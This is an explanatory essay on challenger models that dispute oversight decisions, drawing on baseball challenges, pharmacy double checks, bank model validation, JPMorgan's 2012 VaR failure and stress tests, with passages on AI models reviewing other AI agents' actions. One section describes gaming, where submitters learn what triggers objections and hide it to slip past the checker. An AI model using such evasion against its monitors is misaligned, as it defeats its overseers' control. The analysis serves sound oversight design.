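# Adversarial challenger models as a check on human and AI oversight decisions

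## What a challenger model is and how it can help

A challenger model is a second model that an organisation keeps permanently to dispute the decisions of a system's overseer. The overseer may be a person, such as a loan officer, or another model, such as a program that approves or blocks an AI agent's proposed actions. Banks have run rival models beside their working ones for decades, hospitals ask a second pharmacist or nurse to recheck dangerous doses, and AI developers now use one language model to review what another has approved. They do this for much the same reason. Every overseer makes mistakes, and a second judge who makes different mistakes can expose some of them.

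An oversight decision is a decision to approve, refuse, flag or pass something that a person or an AI system has done or wants to do. The incumbent is the person or model whose decision stands unless someone overturns it. The challenger judges the same cases and can object. The adjudicator settles the disagreement.

### Umpires, players and cameras

Major League Baseball gave these roles to three separate parties in 2026. The home-plate umpire is the incumbent, who calls a pitch a strike if it touches the strike zone, an imaginary rectangle over the plate, and a ball if it misses. According to Sports Illustrated's *How MLB's ABS Challenge System Works*, the batter, catcher or pitcher may challenge the call, but only at once and without help from the bench. Twelve cameras track every pitch, and a computer compares its path with a strike zone scaled to the batter's height. The scoreboard shows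 the result after about 15 seconds. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

In the first season, players disputed 10,557 calls and won 5,686 of the disputes, or 54%, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of theirs, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Players choose which calls to dispute, and the 54% leaves out every wrong call that nobody disputed, so it doesn't measure the umpires' accuracy. A more useful measure is coverage, the share of the incumbent's errors that the challenger exposes by disagreeing. A high success rate doesn't guarantee high coverage. Philadelphia's J.T. Realmuto won 81% of his challenges, the best rate among catchers who made at least 75. Milwaukee's William Contreras won only 57%, but he made 185 challenges and corrected 105 calls, more than any other catcher.

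Challenges work unusually well in baseball because cameras settle each dispute almost exactly. Elsewhere, the adjudicator is usually a person or a model that also makes mistakes. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) describes an AI version for disputes over test questions and answers. One model claims an error, another defends, and a panel of judge models not involved in the dispute votes. A unanimous vote stands. Otherwise, the dispute goes to human adjudicators.

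### Audits, red teams and replacements

An audit examines the checking process more than any single case. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued in revised form in April 2026, a bank's internal auditors evaluate whether its model checks are rigorous and generally do not repeat them. The agencies call this checking "effective challenge" and expect it to come from experts with the independence and standing to get a model changed. An auditor may discover that reviewers were careless months earlier, which is too late to stop any bad approvals.

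A red team is a group that an organisation hires to attack its system for a few weeks. It tests individual cases, but it invents them to look for failures that ordinary traffic might never produce. Once the contract ends, nobody reviews later decisions. A standing challenger reviews the ordinary flow of cases, including routine ones, for as long as the incumbent is at work.

A challenger is harder to distinguish from a replacement, because banks use the same word for both. FICO, which sells software for champion/challenger testing, describes the method in *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*. A lender sends most customers through its current strategy, the champion, and fewer than 10% through a variant with one change, such as looser risk criteria. If the variant clearly does better, it becomes the new champion. Each customer goes through only one strategy,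 so the test doesn't show where the two would have disagreed about the same person. The Open Risk Manual's entry *Challenger Model* covers both uses of the word. A challenger may be one of several models developed side by side, or one that a validation unit builds to review the model in use. A standing challenger keeps its role whether or not it could outperform the champion.

### Four outcomes

When incumbent and challenger each give a yes-or-no verdict on a case, there are four possibilities.

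| Outcome | What the adjudicator sees | What the challenger contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Nothing | Nothing |
| Only the incumbent wrong | An objection | A chance to correct the error |
| Only the challenger wrong | An objection | Extra work, and a risk of spoiling a good decision |
| Both wrong | Nothing | Nothing; the error stands |

A challenger can help only when the incumbent is wrong and the challenger is right. When only the challenger is wrong, its objection wastes effort, and the adjudicator cannot immediately tell the two kinds of objection apart. When both are wrong, the challenger raises no objection, just as when both are right. If their shared mistake is to accept something bad, it is called a false agreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measures false agreement as the share of false claims that two models both accept as true.

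When a question has many possible answers, comparing two models' answers can reveal an error even if both are wrong. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for extracting data from historical documents, relies on this. Two models that misread the same field will often misread it differently, and the method sends those mismatches to a human. If two overseers both wrongly approve a payment, however, their answers match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

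### One thousand proposals

Suppose an incumbent handles 1,000 proposals, of which 100 should be refused. It refuses 80 of these, wrongly approves the other 20, and approves all 900 good ones. A challenger then reviews the 920 approvals. It catches 70% of the bad ones and objects to 5% of the good ones. The 70% rate assumes that the challenger's misses are independent of the incumbent's, so the bad proposals the incumbent missed are no harder for the challenger to catch than other bad proposals.

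- Sound objections: 70% of 20, or 14.
- Mistaken objections: 5% of 900, or 45.
- Approvals on which both are right: 855.
- Bad approvals that both accept: 6.

The challenger objects to only one good proposal in twenty, but about three quarters of its 59 objections are mistaken because good approvals outnumber bad ones by 45 to 1. An adjudicator who is right 80% of the time upholds about 11 of the 14 sound objections and wrongly overturns 9 good approvals. Bad approvals fall from 20 to about 9, and wrong refusals rise from none to 9.

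So the total number of errors falls only slightly, from 20 to about 18, because the challenger has mostly exchanged bad approvals for wrong refusals. If a bad approval means a fatal dose and a wrong refusal means a short delay, that exchange is excellent. If the two errors are equally harmful, the improvement is too small to justify 920 reviews and 59 adjudications. The result also depends heavily on the adjudicator's accuracy. An adjudicator with accuracy *a* corrects 14*a* bad approvals and wrongly overturns 45(1 − *a*) good ones. These numbers are equal when *a* is 45/59, about 76%, and below that the arrangement adds more errors than it removes.

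This challenger is also a worse judge than the incumbent. It catches 70% of bad proposals, compared with the incumbent's 80%, and it objects to some good ones, which the incumbent never does. It would lose any champion/challenger test, but using it as a check still more than halves the number of bad approvals.

These results depend on the challenger's errors being independent of the incumbent's. Suppose the challenger still has a 70% detection rate, so it would miss 30 of the 100 bad proposals if it judged them all, but those 30 include all 20 that the incumbent missed. The challenger then catches none of the 20, because it can detect only bad proposals that the incumbent already refused. It still raises 45 mistaken objections and the adjudicator still upholds 9 of them, so total errors rise from 20 to 29. If the 30 misses were instead all among the 80 bad proposals that the incumbent refused,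 the challenger would catch all 20. Testing the challenger alone would show a 70% detection rate in both cases.

In practice, the errors that two models miss can be partly independent. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review from each of two different models found 85 of 150 known errors, while two reviews from the same model found 64. The two different models found 56 and 64 errors separately, with 35 in common. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 24 in common and found about 96 between them. The second model therefore helped, but less than its own score would suggest.

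### How the benefit disappears

The first danger is convergence, in which a challenger comes to make the same errors as the incumbent. If the two miss bad proposals independently, their joint miss rate is the product of their separate rates, which in the example is 20% times 30%, or 6%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when an AI reviewer shares its training data and blind spots with the model whose code it reviews, the joint rate approaches the miss rate of either one alone.

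Hospitals faced this problem long before AI developers did. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) says in *Independent Double Checks* that a second checker can catch up to 95% of errors, which would cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%. Some of the studies that ISMP lists found lower rates. One on anaesthesia found 58%, and in a simulation second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. ISMP insists that the checker must not know the first result, since asking "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" already suggests the answer. Even separate checks are poor at catching errors with an external cause, such as a badly designed label, because the label misleads both people.

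*Double-Checking* (David U, 2003) reprints a case in which a pharmacist correctly calculated an infant's dose of interferon as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68 into the computer. A second pharmacist recalculated the dose and also got 0.068, but he misread the entry on the screen as 0.068, the number he expected to see, and the tenfold error went through.

Agreement of this kind can go unnoticed until someone changes the challenger. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a Shanghai hospital where a rule-based program checks every outpatient prescription. In early 2024 the program flagged two to four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of one nasal spray. In April pharmacists revised its dosage rules for children aged 3 to 11, and in May it flagged 3,022. Doctors had presumably been writing much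 the same prescriptions before the change.

Gaming is a different problem, in which people or models shape their behaviour to pass the challenger's test without fixing what the test is meant to detect. Suppose that whoever submits the 1,000 proposals learns which features draw objections and removes those features from the bad proposals, so that the catch rate drops from 70% to 20%. Sound objections fall from 14 to 4, and total objections from 59 to 49. The adjudicator now corrects about 3 bad approvals and still wrongly overturns 9 good ones, yet a manager watching the totals would think the proposals had improved.

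A challenger can also be right and still change nothing, because its objections get lost or an adjudicator judges them badly. At the Shanghai hospital, Tang and colleagues found that outcomes depended heavily on how forceful the alert was. Where the program only sent a reminder, 1% of the flagged prescriptions were never issued. The figure was 54% where the doctor had to revise the prescription or type a reason, and 97% where revision was compulsory. Part of the gap may come from the alerts themselves, if reminders concerned milder or more doubtful problems. When a pharmacist was online, the typed reasons went to the pharmacist, and 30 seconds without a reply counted as consent. Pharmacists objected 220 times. The doctors were both incumbent and adjudicator, since they ruled on objections to their own prescriptions. They accepted 160 objections and rejected 60, and in 58 of those 60 cases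 the prescription was issued unchanged or nearly unchanged, according to the system.

Acceptance can be much higher. *Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system*, also from Chinese hospitals, reports that doctors accepted 95.8% of 1,287 pharmacist interventions, most of which offered a ready solution. The objections may have been better, or the pharmacists may have raised only those they expected doctors to accept. ISMP lists deference to authority among the common reasons why double checks fail, and acceptance rates don't count objections that a checker withholds.

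A stronger adjudicator does not always bring clarity either. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-5.5 blindly regraded 40 proofs on which cheaper AI judges and human graders had disagreed. Of the 25 proofs that the AI judges had passed and the humans had failed, GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans on 15 and with the AI judges on 10. Some of these disputes were about whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it, which is as much a question of convention as of mathematics.

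### An honest verdict or assigned opposition

The challenger described so far objects only when it judges a decision wrong. Another design instructs it to oppose every decision. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), which concerns essay grading, an Advocate model presents only an essay's strengths and a Skeptic model only its weaknesses, and neither may give a score. The Skeptic would object even to a flawless essay, so its objection alone carries no information. Only its reasons can be useful, and someone else has to weigh them. If the challenger in the worked example opposed all 920 approvals, an adjudicator who was still right 80% of the time would correctly overturn 16 approvals of bad proposals and wrongly overturn 180 approvals of good ones.

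Many real instructions fall between the two designs, and asking for closer scrutiny can help. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a prompt that told two models to verify a manuscript's claims raised their detection of known errors from 12.1% to 22.2%. But such requests often lead to more false objections too. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that prompts asking for explanations and fixes could make models accept less of the faulty code but reject more of the correct code. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rejected about three quarters of the correct programs in one benchmark when asked for only a verdict, and over 88% when also asked for its reasons. Asking for a set number of faults can be even worse. In one case from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o reported one grammatical error in a passage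 when given no hint, but exactly six when told to expect six, and five of those were invented.

Newer models seem less prone to this, though the evidence is mixed. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had AI systems review research papers, and a panel judged which of their complaints about clean copies were plainly false. GPT-5.5 made 131 complaints about machine-learning papers, 12 of them false. With a more structured prompt, it made 69, of which 9 were false. There were fewer false complaints, but they made up a larger share of what an adjudicator would have to read.

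Human reviewers feel pressure to object even when nobody tells them to. In *Model Validation Need Not Be a Blood Sport*, Hughes (2019) writes that validators feel they must find problems and worry that a clean report will look unserious. He once led an outside team that a financial institution called in when its model builders and internal validators could not agree. He told the team to "have the courage to pass the model unless it was obviously flawed". They built a challenger, found it different but not clearly better, and passed the original. Hughes recommends that two independent teams each build the best model they can, without knowing which will become the champion. The losing team then writes the validation report and uses its own model as the challenger, so that it has formed its opinion of the problem before anyone asks it to object.

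## Effective challenge in banks and JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

Hughes recommends a competition in which a bank pays two teams to solve the same problem and the losing team writes the validation report. The losers know enough to find faults in the winning model and have a strong motive to look for them. They may also have a grudge, and if both teams work from the same customer records, they can make the same error without either team noticing. It is cheaper for one team to build the model and a separate validation unit to build or buy an alternative and compare the two.

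Bankers call this comparison benchmarking. In April 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, suggested several sources for the alternative. For credit risk, a bank can use a vendor's model or data from credit bureaus. To check the price of a complicated security, it can use a more accurate model that is too slow to run every day.

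### Running a challenger beside the champion

Suppose a bank uses a model, the champion, to estimate each loan applicant's chance of defaulting within a year. Its validation unit builds a second model, the challenger, perhaps from different variables, and runs it in shadow, so that it scores every applicant but only the champion's score affects the decision. The unit then looks for groups of borrowers whom the two models score differently. Say the champion gives each of 1,000 self-employed borrowers a 2% chance of default, implying 20 defaults, and the challenger gives them 5%, implying 50. If 48 borrowers default, bad luck is a poor explanation, because when borrowers default independently, a true rate of 2% produces between 11 and 29 defaults more than 95% of the time.

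But borrowers don't always default independently. If a large local employer closed that year, the champion's estimate may have been reasonable and the bank may just have been unlucky. So the unit has to find out both which model came closer and why they differed. The Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to investigate the source and size of any discrepancy, but added that a discrepancy doesn't prove the champion wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction.

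A shadow run can't show whether a challenger would have been right to accept applicants whom the champion rejected, because the bank never lends to them. A lender can find out by letting the challenger decide a small share of live applications, as in the tests that FICO describes, but then the challenger's mistakes cost it money.

Outcomes also take time to appear. A bank must wait a year to learn which borrowers defaulted within a year, and much longer to check a model of 30-year mortgages. For such models, the two agencies recommended "early warning" measures that start soon after the model goes into use. Missed payments in the first few months would be one example.

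Employees can also act as challengers. When a loan officer overrules the model, the bank can record the reason and later check whether the officer's decision was better than the model's. The agencies consider frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model's results, a sign that the model needs revision.

The comparison matters most when a bank wants to replace or adjust a model. The agencies described a test, parallel outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares the forecasts of both the old and the new version with what happened. If the new version doesn't do better, it probably needs more work before the bank uses it.

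### The three conditions

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, made "effective challenge" a guiding principle because a comparison is useless if nobody acts on it. It defined effective challenge as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed, and it named three conditions for this.

The first is incentives. People who didn't build the model, don't use it and have no stake in its approval are more willing to criticise it. A bank can strengthen their motive by tying pay and performance reviews to the quality of their validation work. The Federal Reserve and the OCC wanted banks to judge independence by what reviewers did, rather than treating it as valuable in itself. They accepted that developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party then reviewed it critically.

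Competence means technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. A statistician who has never seen a trading desk may check every equation and still miss that traders use the model for a product it wasn't designed for.

Influence is the power to get something done about a problem. Reviewers need explicit authority to challenge developers and to take their findings to more senior people, and their own boss needs enough rank to make others respond. The agencies suggested judging influence by whether the bank can point to actual cases in which validation led it to change a model or how it used one.

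The agencies were also wary of relying on a model's users to challenge it. Users know the business and often ask good questions, but they are less likely to dispute a result that benefits them. For example, a trader will demand an explanation if their risk estimate doubles overnight, but may not if it halves.

Agreement between two models can also mislead. The Federal Reserve and the OCC accepted that a close match with a benchmark is evidence in a model's favour, but cautioned that it could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the benchmark would be to match a faulty model. Suppose a bank thinks its model has a 10% chance of being seriously wrong, and that the benchmark would match a sound model 95% of the time. If the benchmark's errors are unrelated to the model's, it might match a faulty model only 10% of the time, and a match would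 lower the chance of a serious fault to about 1%. If the two models rely on the same flawed data, the benchmark might match the faulty model 80% of the time, and a match would lower the chance only to about 9%.

The agencies recognised the same danger across a whole bank and told banks to consider aggregate risk. This risk grows when several models share assumptions, data or methods, because one mistake can then affect all of them at once.

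### JPMorgan's new risk model

Less than ten months after the agencies issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase approved a model that would have failed several of the guidance's tests. The bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, also held a "synthetic credit portfolio" of derivatives whose value depended on the market's view of companies' creditworthiness. In a March 2013 report, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012.

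The bank limited the office's risk partly through value at risk, or VaR. A one-day VaR of $100 million at 95% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the growing portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month the CIO switched to a new VaR model, and its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach. *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of the Senate findings by the investment site Insider Monkey, calls the reduction artificial.

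JPMorgan's task force, which reported in January 2013, examined how the bank had approved this model. The analyst who built it had never built a VaR model before. He reported to the trader who had asked for it, and both believed that the old model overstated the risk. The analyst ran the new model in a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand.

The bank had an independent challenger, its Model Review Group. The reviewers saw the spreadsheets and described the process as "error prone", but approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate the calculation. Nobody checked whether it had. The reviewers did only limited back-testing (comparing a model's past estimates with the gains and losses that followed). They reasoned that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate, so they didn't compare the new model's results with the old one's. The task force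 found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the CIO was over its limit and wanted the model quickly.

Investigators later found an elementary error in the spreadsheet, among others. It divided each change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so every change came out half as large as it should have. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the average is 105 and the change is 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. VaR depends on how much rates move, so halving the movements can roughly halve the VaR. The task force couldn't say exactly how much the error had affected VaR, partly because it didn't know whether every instrument was affected. Some of the fall in VaR may also have come from deliberate changes in method.

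Back-testing has a good chance of exposing an error of this size. If daily results follow a bell curve and the reported VaR is half the correct one, losses exceed it on about 20% of days instead of 5%, or about 12 days in 60 trading days instead of 3. Comparing the two models would have been quicker. It could not have shown which was right, but a twofold difference between estimates of the same risk is a good reason to investigate.

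JPMorgan eventually made that comparison in public. In April 2012 it reported that the CIO's average VaR in the first quarter had been $67 million. In May, after returning to the old model, it corrected the figure to $129 million.

### Hundreds of warnings

Besides its VaR limit, the CIO had limits on its sensitivity to credit markets and on its losses in hypothetical crises, along with advisory levels for actual losses. According to the Senate subcommittee, the office breached its limits and advisories more than 330 times from January to April 2012.

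This count overstates the number of separate warnings, because a limit that stays breached generates a new report each day. The size and length of the worst breach are more revealing. The limit capped the portfolio's estimated gain or loss if credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. By February the estimate was far above the limit. Asked to raise it, Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, replied, "I have no memory of this limit", and called it "old and outdated", according to Insider Monkey. By April 17, an automatic notice showed the estimate 1,074% over the limit, or at nearly twelve times the permitted amount, and the breach had lasted 71 days.

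Drew may have been right that the limit was outdated, since a crude measure can misjudge a portfolio in which some positions offset others. But the objection called for an investigation, and a manager who suspects a limit is badly designed can freeze the position while someone designs a better one. Drew didn't order the traders to stop until March 23.

The bank also had something closer to a challenger model. In February, a separate group of analysts used another measure, which banks needed for new capital rules, to estimate the portfolio's possible losses at $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager in the CIO dismissed the figure as "garbage". The portfolio went on to lose about $6.2 billion, but the near-match is partly a coincidence. The $6.3 billion was a loss that the bank should exceed in only one year in a thousand, not a prediction for 2012, so Insider Monkey gives the model too much credit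 when it writes that the estimate "proved correct".

The estimate should still have raised an alarm. A rough conversion puts the CIO's VaR on the same scale, assuming that daily results are independent and follow a bell curve and that positions stay the same. The one-day VaR of $66 million then corresponds to a one-in-a-thousand-year loss of about $2 billion, and the old model's $132 million to about $4 billion. Some gap was to be expected, because real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts and the portfolio was growing. But a gap of more than $4 billion warranted a more serious response than calling the estimate "garbage".

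Reports of the breaches went to the CIO's managers and to risk officers elsewhere in the bank, and some went to the OCC. According to the newspaper Dawn, the Senate investigators found that the bank had told the OCC about the breaches and the change of model, and that the agency raised no concerns at the time. An OCC spokesman later acknowledged shortcomings in its supervision. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a slide presentation from July, described the CIO's "judgment, execution and escalation" in the first quarter as poor.

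Dawn also mentions emails in which a quantitative engineer at the bank explained how to rearrange its modelling to mask the growing risk. If the investigators read them correctly, this was gaming of the risk model, and it worked because the people who wanted a lower number could influence the model that produced it. But the analyst and the trader may have sincerely believed that the old model was too cautious. A reviewer doesn't need to know which is true, because the remedy in either case is to have someone with no stake in the answer compare both models with actual results.

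### Which condition was missing

The most obvious failure was a lack of influence. The bank's limits and its second model both produced objections that reached people who could have acted on them, but those people raised the limits, disputed the measures or did nothing. Drew ran the office whose limits she was asked to raise, so she was in effect both incumbent and adjudicator, much like the Shanghai doctors who ruled on objections to their own prescriptions. The bank's task force found that the office's risk committee met infrequently. The office's chief risk officer was new in early 2012 and was still learning the job as the traders built up their positions.

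Incentives seem to have mattered more than influence or competence in the approval of the VaR model. The Model Review Group had the power to refuse the model. Its reviewers were also competent enough to notice that manual spreadsheets are prone to errors, although skipping the comparison with the old model was a poor technical judgment as well as a departure from the 2011 guidance. But the traders wanted a lower VaR, the developer worked for one of them, and the reviewers were under pressure to finish. Some risk managers in the CIO told the task force that they didn't feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices.

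So the bank lacked effective challenge in two ways. The Model Review Group accepted a faulty model. This was a false agreement, and more influence would not have helped because the group had no objection to press. The limits and the second model did indicate problems, but managers ignored them, so better incentives for reviewers would have changed little in that case.

It's hard to say whether a correct VaR would have prevented the loss. It would have kept the office over its limit through February and March, while the portfolio was growing fastest. But executives had already raised the VaR limit once, and they let another measure stay in breach for 71 days, so they might well have done the same with VaR. It's also impossible to tell from one case how often banks that meet all three conditions avoid such losses, since successful challenges rarely lead to a Senate report.

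### The 2026 revision

On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge but changes its conditions. It renames competence "expertise", adds organisational standing to influence, and replaces incentives with independence. It still mentions misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a conflict that a bank should manage.

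That substitution could matter because a validation unit can be independent on an organisation chart and still have little reason to examine models closely. In 2011 the agencies wanted pay and performance reviews to reward critical work, but the list of conditions no longer encourages banks to do this. Under the new guidance, however, validation is judged by its rigour and effectiveness rather than by where the reviewers sit in the organisation, which partly answers this concern.

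The agencies kept the idea of aggregate risk almost unchanged, including the warning about common assumptions, data and methods. They say less about benchmarking, which they now present mainly as an option for models whose theoretical construction is difficult to evaluate. Their account of validation no longer includes the caution about false comfort. A bank can still infer that caution from the passage on aggregate risk, but it would have to work out for itself that a benchmark using the same data as a model shares the model's mistakes.

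Some other changes bear directly on what happened at JPMorgan:

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with serious flaws or unfinished validation | No use, or only under very tight constraints, until the bank fixes serious flaws | Use before validation is finished can be acceptable, for example when business is urgent, with suitable controls |
| Spreadsheets | Especially prone to model risk | Simple arithmetic in them doesn't count as a model |
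| Periodic review | At least once a year for each model | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Banks covered | All that the two agencies supervise, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |

JPMorgan would still fall under the new guidance, and its VaR model would still count as a model because it applied statistical theory to produce an estimate. But the error itself was simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet, and a bank that sorts its spreadsheets by the new definition could overlook a similar error. The provision for urgent business is more worrying. The CIO could have said in January 2012 that it urgently needed its new model, and the urgency would have come from breaching its limit under the old one. The 2011 guidance also let banks use models they could not yet validate, but mainly when the obstacle was something like a lack of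 data.

The agencies also state that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's notice, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), adds the word "alone". A footnote in SR 26-2 explains that supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. But they can't criticise a bank merely because its validation unit lacks the standing to get a model changed.

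There is a reasonable case for the revised guidance. According to the law firm Davis Polk, many people considered the 2011 guidance too prescriptive and unclear in important places. A bank that validates hundreds of minor models to satisfy an examiner has less time for the few that could ruin it. The revised guidance lets it concentrate on models that affect large portfolios or serve important purposes. But internal challengers lose some outside support. When traders ignored a validator, the validator could once argue that examiners would object, and that argument is now weaker. Supervisors also run their own models in annual stress tests of the largest banks, but those tests don't examine every model a bank uses.

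### Generative AI

SR 26-2 covers simpler kinds of AI, but not generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance on effective challenge therefore applies to a conventional statistical model that a bank uses to approve payments, but not to a language model that the bank uses to replace or challenge it.

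When the agencies issued SR 26-2, the OCC (2026) wrote that they planned to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such requests invite comments and often come before new rules or guidance. A July 9 briefing by the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described the request as planned, and there is no clear sign that the agencies have issued it since. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the federal banking agencies had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

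The OCC has since taken a partial step on its own with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework released on November 4 to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The OCC intends the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems, and one of its sixteen components is "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge". According to the framework, a system's risk may depend more on what it can do than on how sophisticated it is, so a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees write drafts.

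The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explains that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards. Banks may find some of the older model risk principles instructive, but they can adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to the system's possible consequences, how quickly it changes and how far it relies on outside suppliers. Reliance on suppliers is likely to be a common problem for challengers. If a bank buys its working model and its challenger from the same AI company, the two systems may have much the same training even if separate teams run them.

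## Bank stress tests: what happens when the challenger is known

A large bank can't dismiss its regulator's estimate as "garbage", as managers at JPMorgan could with one from the bank's own analysts. Each year the Federal Reserve runs its own models on data from the largest US banks to project how much each would lose in a severe recession. The projection sets part of the bank's capital requirement, the amount of shareholders' money it must keep to absorb losses. The Fed's figure applies even if the bank's own models project a smaller loss.

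That gives the challenger influence, but it also gives banks good reason to study the Fed's models and arrange their business to do well on them, because a higher requirement can tie up billions of dollars. From December 2024 to September 2026, the Fed and the banks argued over how much of those models to publish. An earlier regulator had already tried full publication with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

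### From a recession to a capital requirement

The first of these tests took place in 2009, during the financial crisis. As Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, recounts in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), regulators examined 19 institutions and told 10 of them to raise a total of $75 billion. They estimated the losses partly through repeated discussions with the banks. In the annual tests that followed, the Fed has projected most losses with models it develops and runs itself.

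The Federal Reserve's stress test begins with a hypothetical recession in which unemployment peaks at 10% or more. Banks supply detailed data on their loans and trading, and the Fed's models use the data and the scenario to project revenue and losses. The Fed then tracks each bank's capital ratio, which is roughly shareholders' money divided by assets, with riskier assets counting for more. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the "stress capital buffer" is the fall from the starting ratio to the lowest projected one, plus a year of planned dividends. The buffer can't be less than 2.5%.

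Suppose a bank has $500 billion in risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 12%. The Fed projects a low point of 9%, and planned dividends amount to 0.5%, so the buffer is 3.5%, or $17.5 billion. If the bank's own model puts the low point at 10%, the bank thinks the buffer should be 2.5%, or $12.5 billion. The bank must therefore hold $5 billion more capital than it thinks necessary, which it could otherwise have lent against or returned to shareholders.

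The Fed both challenges the banks' projections and decides the outcome. Its objections therefore can't get lost, as objections did at JPMorgan, but its mistakes become requirements that banks must meet. The Fed also depends on the banks for data. If a bank has overstated its borrowers' incomes, its own projection and the Fed's will probably both be too optimistic.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

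Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them against default. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US mortgage debt. In 1992, Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate them and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO spent almost a decade designing it. The companies had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad house prices and interest rates, plus another 30% for management and operational risks. In a 2002 paper that Fannie Mae published, Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that a company meeting this standard had "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

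Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than their regulator's stress test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) investigates why the test gave no warning.

OFHEO's model estimated a mortgage's chance of default from features such as its age and its size relative to the value of the house. OFHEO fitted it to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. Frame and his colleagues concentrated on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO's data were confidential, so they used a commercial dataset that identified loans belonging to the two companies. They compared the published model with one they re-estimated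 every quarter on the previous seven years of data. A third version also used credit scores, loan documentation, local unemployment and county house prices.

To separate errors in the model from errors in predicting the economy, they first gave each version the house prices and interest rates that actually followed. Even then, the published model predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default over two years, both at the end of 2007 and in 2008. The actual rates were about 2.0% and 2.5%. Re-estimating the model cut the errors after 2006 by about half. In data from before 2000, someone who had borrowed more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as someone who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the ratio was 16. Among the extra variables, unemployment and county house prices helped most, while credit scores and documentation made little difference.

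The three economists then reran the stress test. The table gives the quarter in which projected losses passed 0.45% of the mortgages. The law required that much capital for guarantees regardless of the test result.

| Model | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual house prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2001, never updated | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
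| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Second quarter of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

With OFHEO's house prices, the published model projected losses of only 0.51% when the government took over. The re-estimated version gave 1.7%, and the version with extra variables about 3.7%.

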